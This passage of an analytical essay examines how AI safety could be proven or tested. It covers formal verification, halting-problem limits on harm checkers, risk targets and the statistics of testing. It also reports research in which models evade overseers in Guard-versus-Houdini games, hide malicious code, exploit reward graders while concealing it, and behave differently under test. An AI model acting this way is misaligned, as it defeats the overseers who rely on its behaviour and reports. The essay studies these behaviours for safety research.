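The specification is that `total` never exceeds 50. Tests could not establish this, because the possible sequences of requests are endless, but the proof takes a few lines. At the start of the day, `total` is 0. If it is at most 50 before a request, it is still at most 50 afterwards, because the program either leaves it unchanged or has just checked that the new value is at most 50. So it is at most 50 after any number of requests. Computer scientists call such a statement an invariant, because it stays true on every pass through a loop.

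Suppose that the patient has had 50 units and a nurse mistypes the next request as minus 20. The program subtracts 20 from `total`, but the pump cannot take the drug back out. It will then deliver another 20 units, and the patient will have had 70. The theorem is still true, because `total` never rose above 50, but it doesn't limit how much of the drug the patient receives. A programmer could fix this by rejecting negative requests. Even then, the proof would guarantee safety only if the motor delivers what the program orders and 50 units is a safe dose for this patient.

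### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this method to AI systems that act in the world. The design has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and may limit the probability of a bad outcome instead of forbidding it. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

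One of their examples is an AI system that designs DNA sequences for a laboratory to make. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the specification would require the laboratory to reject sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxin. When the AI proposed a sequence, the verifier would use the world model to calculate an upper bound on the risk. The laboratory would make the sequence only if the bound was low enough, and would reject it if the verifier could find no bound. Nobody would have to understand how the AI had designed the sequence, because the guarantee would apply to the output.

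Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
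| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A proof that people can read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only the top three of the verifier's eleven grades as strong enough. The lowest of these is testing with a formula for how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. The next is a reliable upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. "Guaranteed" therefore covers proofs and limits on probability, but not the third kind of assurance distinguished earlier, a reviewed judgement.

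The design also includes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens as the system runs. If they diverge, the guarantee no longer applies, and a simpler backup takes over. The backup is necessary because some systems, such as the controller of a self-driving car on a motorway, cannot safely just stop.

### Code that carries its own proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that computers should refuse to run powerful AI unless it comes with a proof. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. With this method, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it meets some specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

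Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to go through a finished proof once. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. An AI that nobody trusts could therefore write a program and its proof, and people would only have to trust the checker. If the checker and its axioms were sound, the AI could not prove a false theorem, however intelligent it was.

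Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that anyone could easily verify a large neural network directly, because its inner workings are too messy. They would have neural networks learn a task, then use AI to extract what they learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. They think this need not make the result slower or less capable, since neural networks' special strength is learning, and other kinds of program can run just as efficiently. The extraction step is the most speculative. They concede that if an AI had to translate its own knowledge into code, it might need to be about as capable as a human, and by then it might be too late.

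They also argue that proof is the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, the property can be violated, and a capable adversary may find out how. That is right in principle, but the shortest proof might be impossibly long. A machine with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. If researchers fail to find a proof, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe for reasons too complicated to write down.

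### Progress by 2026

The largest public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

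The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple, then its director, had planned to fund a team to develop AI that could use the programme's verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme had cancelled that work and moved £18 million into the tools themselves because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann writes that it also changed direction because a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

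The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in real use, including the code on millions of Android devices. Engineers have already written such proofs on a smaller scale. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which used verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, in real systems such as a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes AI will change that.

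All this could be very useful without bringing anyone close to a proof that a frontier model is safe. Most of the programme's current targets are ordinary programs, which have readable code and a fairly clear purpose, while a neural network has neither. Researchers do prove things about neural networks, but usually on a small scale. A typical proof shows that an image classifier will still give a particular photograph the same label if no pixel changes by more than some small amount. The proof covers an infinite number of altered versions of that photograph, but a second photograph needs its own proof.

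An annual competition compares the tools for this work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports their results on many separate problems, some of which they settled in a few seconds and some of which they failed to settle. VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, was among the largest networks in the competition's earlier years. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. No comparable proof covers the general behaviour of a frontier language model.

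Faster computers may not close this gap. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on the worst-case difficulty of verification. For simple feed-forward networks, in which information passes in one direction, deciding whether an alignment property holds for every input is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time as the hardest cases get larger. The problem is harder still for some simplified versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and no method exists for systems that can carry out any computation.

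### Why no checker can judge every program

The last of those results goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 considered the halting problem, which is whether a general method could tell if a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that always answered correctly. A programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is that the program would stop, and stopping if the answer is that it would run forever.

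When Contrary is given its own text as input, it runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to AI safety. Imagine a harm checker that could take any program, with any input, and correctly decide whether running it would harm people. Then take any program T and any input I, and build this:

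```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I, isolated from the world
    harm someone
```

HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T stops, and T cannot harm anyone itself because it is isolated. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T stops, so running a perfect harm checker on HaltHarm would show whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved is impossible, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

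The argument works for any definition of harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result, that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem applies only to behaviour, but safety is mostly about behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that a checker can decide structural questions, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

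Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. They conclude that no algorithm could reliably contain one, which would mean blocking it whenever it would do harm and at no other time.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that even if someone built a safe system, it would be impossible to prove that it was safe. He supports this partly by quoting other researchers, such as Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" human-level AI is feasible and points out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics changes. These doubts are serious, but they are expert intuitions about complicated systems, and the halting problem does not prove them.

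### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that some programs are safe, as in the pump example, where the program can run without end. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this point. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

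Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers to show how hard such problems are, but the example now also supports CSER's point. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. A 2016 preprint of their paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, reported that the best known five-state program ran for 47,176,870 steps and that about 40 others remained unsettled. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, and proof-checking software confirmed the result, but this took decades for programs far simpler than any AI.

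CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, since engineers could design one that cannot. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued, without proof, that such restrictions would make a system useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER's argument about what is possible is stronger. But people already let AI agents write and run their own programs because this makes the agents more useful, so a developer who followed CSER's advice would lose some of that usefulness.

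A less drastic option is to check each program that an agent writes before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must keep programs from performing a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. Running a copy in isolation will eventually expose any program that would open the safe, but if the safe stays closed, the gatekeeper may never be able to tell whether the program is harmless or just slow. One program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century. In a simulation, a version of the program checked every such even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe, but this does not rule out that a larger number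 would make it do so.

A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle, because the gatekeeper can run an isolated copy for the whole time allowed. But no quicker check can be right about every program. Someone could write a program that runs the quicker check on its own code and then does the opposite of what the check predicts, as Contrary does.

The gatekeeper can avoid having to judge every program correctly by admitting only those that come with a proof. The Linux operating system already does something like this with small programs that extend its core, admitting only those it can prove safe. Such a gatekeeper never admits a program that breaks the specification, but it must reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a safe program for any given set of rules. The program searches for its own safety certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. No sound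 set of rules can certify this program, so it never opens the safe and is harmless.

A conditional development policy has the same structure as this gatekeeper. The impossibility theorem therefore implies only that the policy will sometimes hold back a safe system, which is no objection to it. The theorem is a much stronger objection to a rule that promises to approve every safe system and reject every dangerous one.

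How often the gatekeeper would reject something useful is a separate question. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and almost all of those opened the safe quickly. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test missed none. He concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker and is rare in ordinary ones. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI trying to get a dangerous program past the gatekeeper would not write one at random.

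*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes to avoid the problem by building AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and by requiring that the system always reaches a stopping point. Alignment would then be part of the design, so nobody would have to look for it in a finished model. Developers of current frontier models do something close to the opposite, training the models first and examining them later.

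Even Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods may work. They write that, in the best case, a checker's error rate would be "arbitrarily small, yet positive". A policy that required certainty about every possible system would rule out such a checker, but one that allowed a very low risk might not.

### What the specification leaves out

A proof covers only what the specification requires. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a well-known story that, for 15 years, the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. They use it to show how careless people can be with critical systems, but it also illustrates this limit of verification. A lock could be proven to open only for the correct code and still be useless if everyone could guess the code.

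The problem gets worse as the task becomes more general. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, and the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest and see a doctor in the morning. Whether this harms him depends on the state of his heart, how far he is from a hospital, and what he would have done without the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification for such a chatbot would need a very detailed world model. They also call "harm" a vague predicate, meaning that reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would avoid some of these difficulties, but researchers would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

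Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm. Ammann's programme would let a specification limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For the man with chest pain, the baseline would be a chatbot that stayed silent. This makes the question more precise, but someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful and how likely each would have been. Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risks as partly a social question, to be settled with the people it affects.

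A developer could also train a neural network to recognise harm and use its output in the specification. The proof would then establish only that the system avoids whatever this network classifies as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks something well in normal conditions often stops doing so once someone optimises for it. A capable system searching through millions of plans for one that passes may well find a harmful one that the network classifies as safe.

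Their main reply is to start with narrower specifications. People can state precisely what it means for a computer to be impossible to log into without the right credentials, for a DNA synthesiser to be unable to make certain pathogens, or for a chip to work only in certain places. A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Researchers can also choose specifications stricter than safety requires, accepting that these will rule out some harmless behaviour.

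Narrow specifications seem to be the most practical part of the programme, and they could prevent some catastrophes. But proving that a general-purpose system meets them would not prove that it is safe. For example, a model might be provably unable to order dangerous DNA or break into a power station, yet still persuade an employee there to let someone in.

### When the world model is wrong

Even with a perfect specification, a safety proof relies on a world model that may contain mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues respond first that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step the system takes. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the chance that it is really safe for all of them is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

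With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only about 37 per cent for 1,000. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or shut down. The guarantee is also no better than the estimate of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world and hold in the situations that the system actually brings about. An AI that searches for plans that are acceptable according to its world model may tend to find plans for which the model is wrong.

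People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that the world model could instead allow for a range of things people might do, and the verifier could check that the system is safe in every case. A household robot, for example, would have to be safe whether the person in front of it stood still, turned around or fell over. The range has to include what people really do, but if it is too wide, the verifier may be unable to approve anything useful, since almost any action is dangerous if people respond badly enough.

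They have a better answer to Goertzel's worry about physics. Current theories are extremely accurate within certain limits, and a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They concede that physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws.

They also reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage over a test with unstated assumptions, though the assumptions could still be false. They further argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. But the AI's model might be incomprehensible to humans, in which case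 people could not audit it before relying on the proof.

Supporters hope that proofs could help rival governments trust each other's AI, since each side could check the other's proofs for itself. The governments would first have to agree on the specification and the world model. They would also need to know that a proof applied to the system actually running in the other country's data centres. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with letting outsiders check a proof without revealing secrets about the system.

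## Safety targets and how much testing would show they are met

Nobody has a proof that covers the general behaviour of a frontier model, so a developer trying to show that one is safe will probably run it many times and count the failures. Whether the count is low enough depends on how much risk people will accept.

### How small a risk counts as safe

Engineers usually state a safety target as a rate. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a critical system that only just met this target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, and their risks add up, so each needs a strict target. The target left out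 software faults because certifiers did not trust any method of estimating them.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that some targets had become stricter. The emergency protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the limit for a newer reactor design was once in a billion. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two American limits, one for deaths in flying and one for damage to a reactor's core.

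In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform (2025), summarising a podcast interview with him, describes this as a yearly limit.

| Event | Highest acceptable risk | Source |
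|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion per hour | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Fatality in flying | 1 in 100,000 per hour | Engels and colleagues |
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per year | Engels and colleagues |
| Failure of Sizewell B's protection system | 1 in 10 million per demand | Littlewood and Strigini |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | Russell |

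Russell's figure is a rough judgement. He starts from a meltdown limit a thousand times stricter than the American limit on core damage. But he makes the extinction limit only ten to a hundred times stricter than his meltdown limit, although extinction would kill vastly more people. He has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV. This seems sensible, since a limit suited to leaks of personal data would be far too loose for engineered pandemics.

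### Per hour, per year and once only

These limits have different units, so they can't be compared directly. One failure per billion hours is about a 1 in 114,000 chance of failure per year for an aircraft that flies continuously. If 400 reactors each just met the American limit, there would be core damage at one of them about every 25 years. A protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands would fail about once in 27 years if the plant needed it daily, and once in 10,000 years if it needed it annually.

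AI executives usually estimate the probability of catastrophe without naming a period, so comparing their estimates with a yearly limit requires choosing a period. The article that quotes Russell reports estimates of 25 per cent from the head of Anthropic and 10 per cent from the head of Google. If the 10 per cent is spread evenly over 20 years, it comes to about 0.5 per cent a year, roughly 500,000 times the looser end of Russell's range. Russell says that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", so he may have made a similar conversion.

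A risk taken only once also raises a different moral question. An airline can weigh its expected accidents against the benefits of millions of flights, but humanity can't average extinction over many attempts. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two members of his family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers in both examples at least know the odds, and the taxi passenger can turn down the offer.

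### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He calls this the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton later said he had approved the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, after calculating that the odds of the explosion igniting the atmosphere were slightly less than one in three million, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Tegmark told the newspaper that his own calculation for highly advanced AI gave 90 per cent.

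Tegmark did the underlying research with Engels and two other students. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tried to oversee a "Houdini" trying to evade it. In one game, Houdini hid a malicious function in a computer program and the Guard inspected the code. In another, a third model narrated a story in which Houdini tried to escape from an AI company. The other two games were a debate before a judge and the party game Mafia.

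The researchers then rated each player on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. To oversee a much stronger system, developers might work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This narrows the gap at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. If each of ten stages worked 95 per cent of the time, all ten would work only 60 per cent of the time.

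Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for overseeing a system 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer. With that number, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in the debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent with the hidden code and 9.4 per cent in the escape story. The failure rates in the last two games are close to Tegmark's 90 per cent.

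These percentages describe games, however, and the researchers warn that such games are very different from a real escape. The hidden code was also simpler than a real attack. Compton's question concerned a physical reaction, and there is no comparable theory of how AI escapes control. The exercise is useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the answer changes. Tegmark hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules, but the companies could agree on a wrong figure if they shared a mistaken assumption.

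### The rule of three

Testing can put a limit on a failure rate even if the system never fails. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of its tasks, and that each task is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean tasks can rule out any value of p that would have produced such a good record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value she can't rule out is the one for which

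(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is about one in 100. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

To show that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. If the system then performed a billion tasks a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure gave someone the wrong opening hours for a shop, but not if it helped someone make a weapon.

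Safe systems can also fail the test. A system ten times safer than the target would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once in three million trials. Under a conditional development policy, it would then stay prohibited unless the rules allowed a longer test. A developer could still establish the same bound with one failure, but would need about 4.7 million trials in total. A regulator would also need to know about every attempt, because a system right at the limit passes the original test 5 per cent of the time. A developer who could quietly repeat the test 14 times with such a system would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

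### How long the tests would take

Self-driving cars are a good example because people already know how dangerous human drivers are. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. By the rule of three, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

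This assumes that the cars never kill anyone. To estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Safer cars are harder to assess because they cause fewer deaths.

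In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and the 275 million miles in about five months. But a fleet that large would probably consist of cars already in everyday use, so the public would bear the risk during the test. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles without that distribution, so the objection does not apply to that figure.

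Aviation's target is much harder to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

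Reaching the required failure rate by finding and fixing faults would take too long. In one program that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, the failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

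AI developers have an advantage over Boeing because they can copy a model and run millions of tests at once. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but warned that the main doubt would then be whether the test setup was accurate and could tell right answers from wrong ones. This doubt is serious for language models because nobody can read three million medical conversations, so a developer would probably use another model to mark them. If that model caught only half the failures, three million apparently clean conversations would show only that the failure rate was below two in a million, rather than one in a million. If it missed one kind of failure altogether, even a billion conversations would not reveal that kind.

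### What prior knowledge can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine what they already believe with the results of a test. Littlewood and Strigini first consider a tester with no prior knowledge. After a system has run for some period without failing, she should give it an even chance of running for the same period again. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, she would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. She could test for less time if she began with a more favourable belief, but her conclusion would then rest mostly on that belief. If she tested for only a thousand hours and wanted an even chance of a million hours without failure, she would have to believe the system was almost that reliable before the test began.

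This makes it important not to exaggerate what an expert knows. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is not certain that her claim about a system is true. Conservative Bayesian methods use her stated confidence and the worst case for whatever she leaves unstated.

For example, suppose that engineers are 90 per cent sure that a short shutdown program has no dangerous fault. They have no idea how often it would fail if they were wrong. The program then passes a million trials. Let u be the chance that a faulty program would have passed them too. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a failure in the next million trials is

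0.1 × u × (1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1 × u).

The chance of a failure in the next million trials is never more than about 2.6 per cent, whatever the value of u. A serious fault would probably have shown up already, and a very rare one is unlikely to cause a failure in that many trials. Without the engineers' prior knowledge, the chance would have been 50 per cent. Over an unlimited future, the upper limit on the chance of failure returns to 10 per cent, because a fault can be rare enough to go undetected in any finite test.

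The improvement depends on having good reasons for the 90 per cent confidence. Engineers might have such reasons for a short program if they inspected every line or proved that it meets its specification. It is hard to see what would justify similar confidence that a frontier model has no dangerous behaviour.

A company's record with earlier models adds little evidence that its next one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the next one is unsafe would still be one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but companies usually build a new model so that it can do more.

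### Why the assumptions are weak for frontier AI

A test result applies only to the system the developer tested. Companies retrain their models, change their instructions and give them new tools, and any of these changes could introduce a new failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. To be as confident in the new version as in the old one, a developer would have to know that the change was harmless or repeat a long test, so three million trials are much less useful if the model changes every month.

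The trials also have to resemble real use. A program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another, and some users of AI want it to fail. The protected model in Finke's example withstood paid testers, but members of the public soon broke its safeguards. Testers couldn't have predicted this with the rule of three, which assumes that failures occur at random, because attackers look for failures and share what works. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

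Failures can be correlated, too. Suppose a developer writes 3,000 scenarios and produces 1,000 slightly different versions of each. If the model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, the three million trials amount to 3,000, and the upper bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. The same problem arises in use, since every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. An average of 1,000 failures a day could mean 1,000 unrelated mistakes every day, or it could mean nothing for almost three years and then a million failures at once, which would be much harder for society to cope with.

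Correlation also weakens the case for using several safeguards. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000, and their misses are independent, one attack in a million will get past both. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 programs, written separately to do the same job, on a million inputs. The programs failed together much more often than independence would imply. Some inputs are hard, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. AI filters may have even more in common, especially if their developers trained them on the same examples.

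Finally, an irreversible catastrophe leaves no record of failures to learn from. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules that regulators can revise as they gather evidence from pilot studies and early use. This works for cars because investigators can study fatal crashes. Nobody could study human extinction afterwards, and anyone alive to check the record will find no extinctions in it. Even if each past year counted as an independent trial, it would take 300 million years without an extinction to show that the yearly risk was below one in 100 million. Our species has existed for roughly a thousandth of that time. A clean record alone could therefore never satisfy a conditional policy that adopted Russell's figure as its standard of proof.

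### What testing can still establish

Testing is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100 attempts, 300 trials will almost certainly reveal it. Engels and colleagues needed few rounds of the games they studied for the same reason. They ran the escape story only 50 times for each pair of models, which is plenty to show that a Guard often loses.

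Tests without failures can also support modest claims, particularly about common harms. Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months, to show that its injury rate was no worse than human drivers'. For an AI system, 30,000 independent and realistic trials without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 10,000. That could be enough for a tool that sorts invoices, or for one whose mistakes somebody will catch.

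The British nuclear industry's guidelines used the same figure as a limit. Nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A power station that needed greater safety had to have separate protection, beyond the software. An AI developer could similarly limit what a model can do, so that safety does not depend on the model almost never failing.

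Some safeguards might be testable to a high standard. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check it against the aviation target in about 16 days. An emergency switch that cuts power to a data centre might come close to these conditions. However, the calculation applies only if real emergencies resemble the tests, and a capable AI system acting to avoid shutdown might do something the testers had never tried.

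In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini saw three options when a safety target is too strict for anyone to show that a system meets it. People could use the system with limited confidence that it meets the target, decide not to use it, or set a less strict target, at least for the system's early life. They thought that relaxing the target should be an openly political decision about acceptable risk, and that nobody should disguise it by overstating the technical evidence.

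## What experiments show about detecting unsafe models

Testers can only count the failures they recognise, and some of the most worrying faults would be hard to recognise. A model might pursue an aim its developers never intended, yet behave normally whenever someone checked. When testers find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody knows whether they missed a fault. Researchers therefore run blind audits, in which one team plants a fault in a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what was planted, so they can measure how often the second team finds it.

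### Finding planted faults

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots using an automated grader that predicts which answers people will prefer. Marks's team trained a model to exploit systematic errors in such graders and to conceal that it was doing so. If a grader wrongly favoured long answers, for example, such a model would pad its answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. This result was encouraging, but it came from only one model with one fault. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a copy of the model for other researchers to audit,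 though people who already know the hidden objective can't repeat the audit blind.

Automated auditors can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted. It also found unplanted behaviours that appear in Anthropic's published report on its Claude 4 models.

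AuditBench uses harder targets. Its 14 hidden behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced 56 models. An automated auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, a helper that wrote many varied prompts for the model.

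The training method made at least as much difference as the tools. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve additional tools made it do worse. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which group future frontier models will resemble. Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model. But the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

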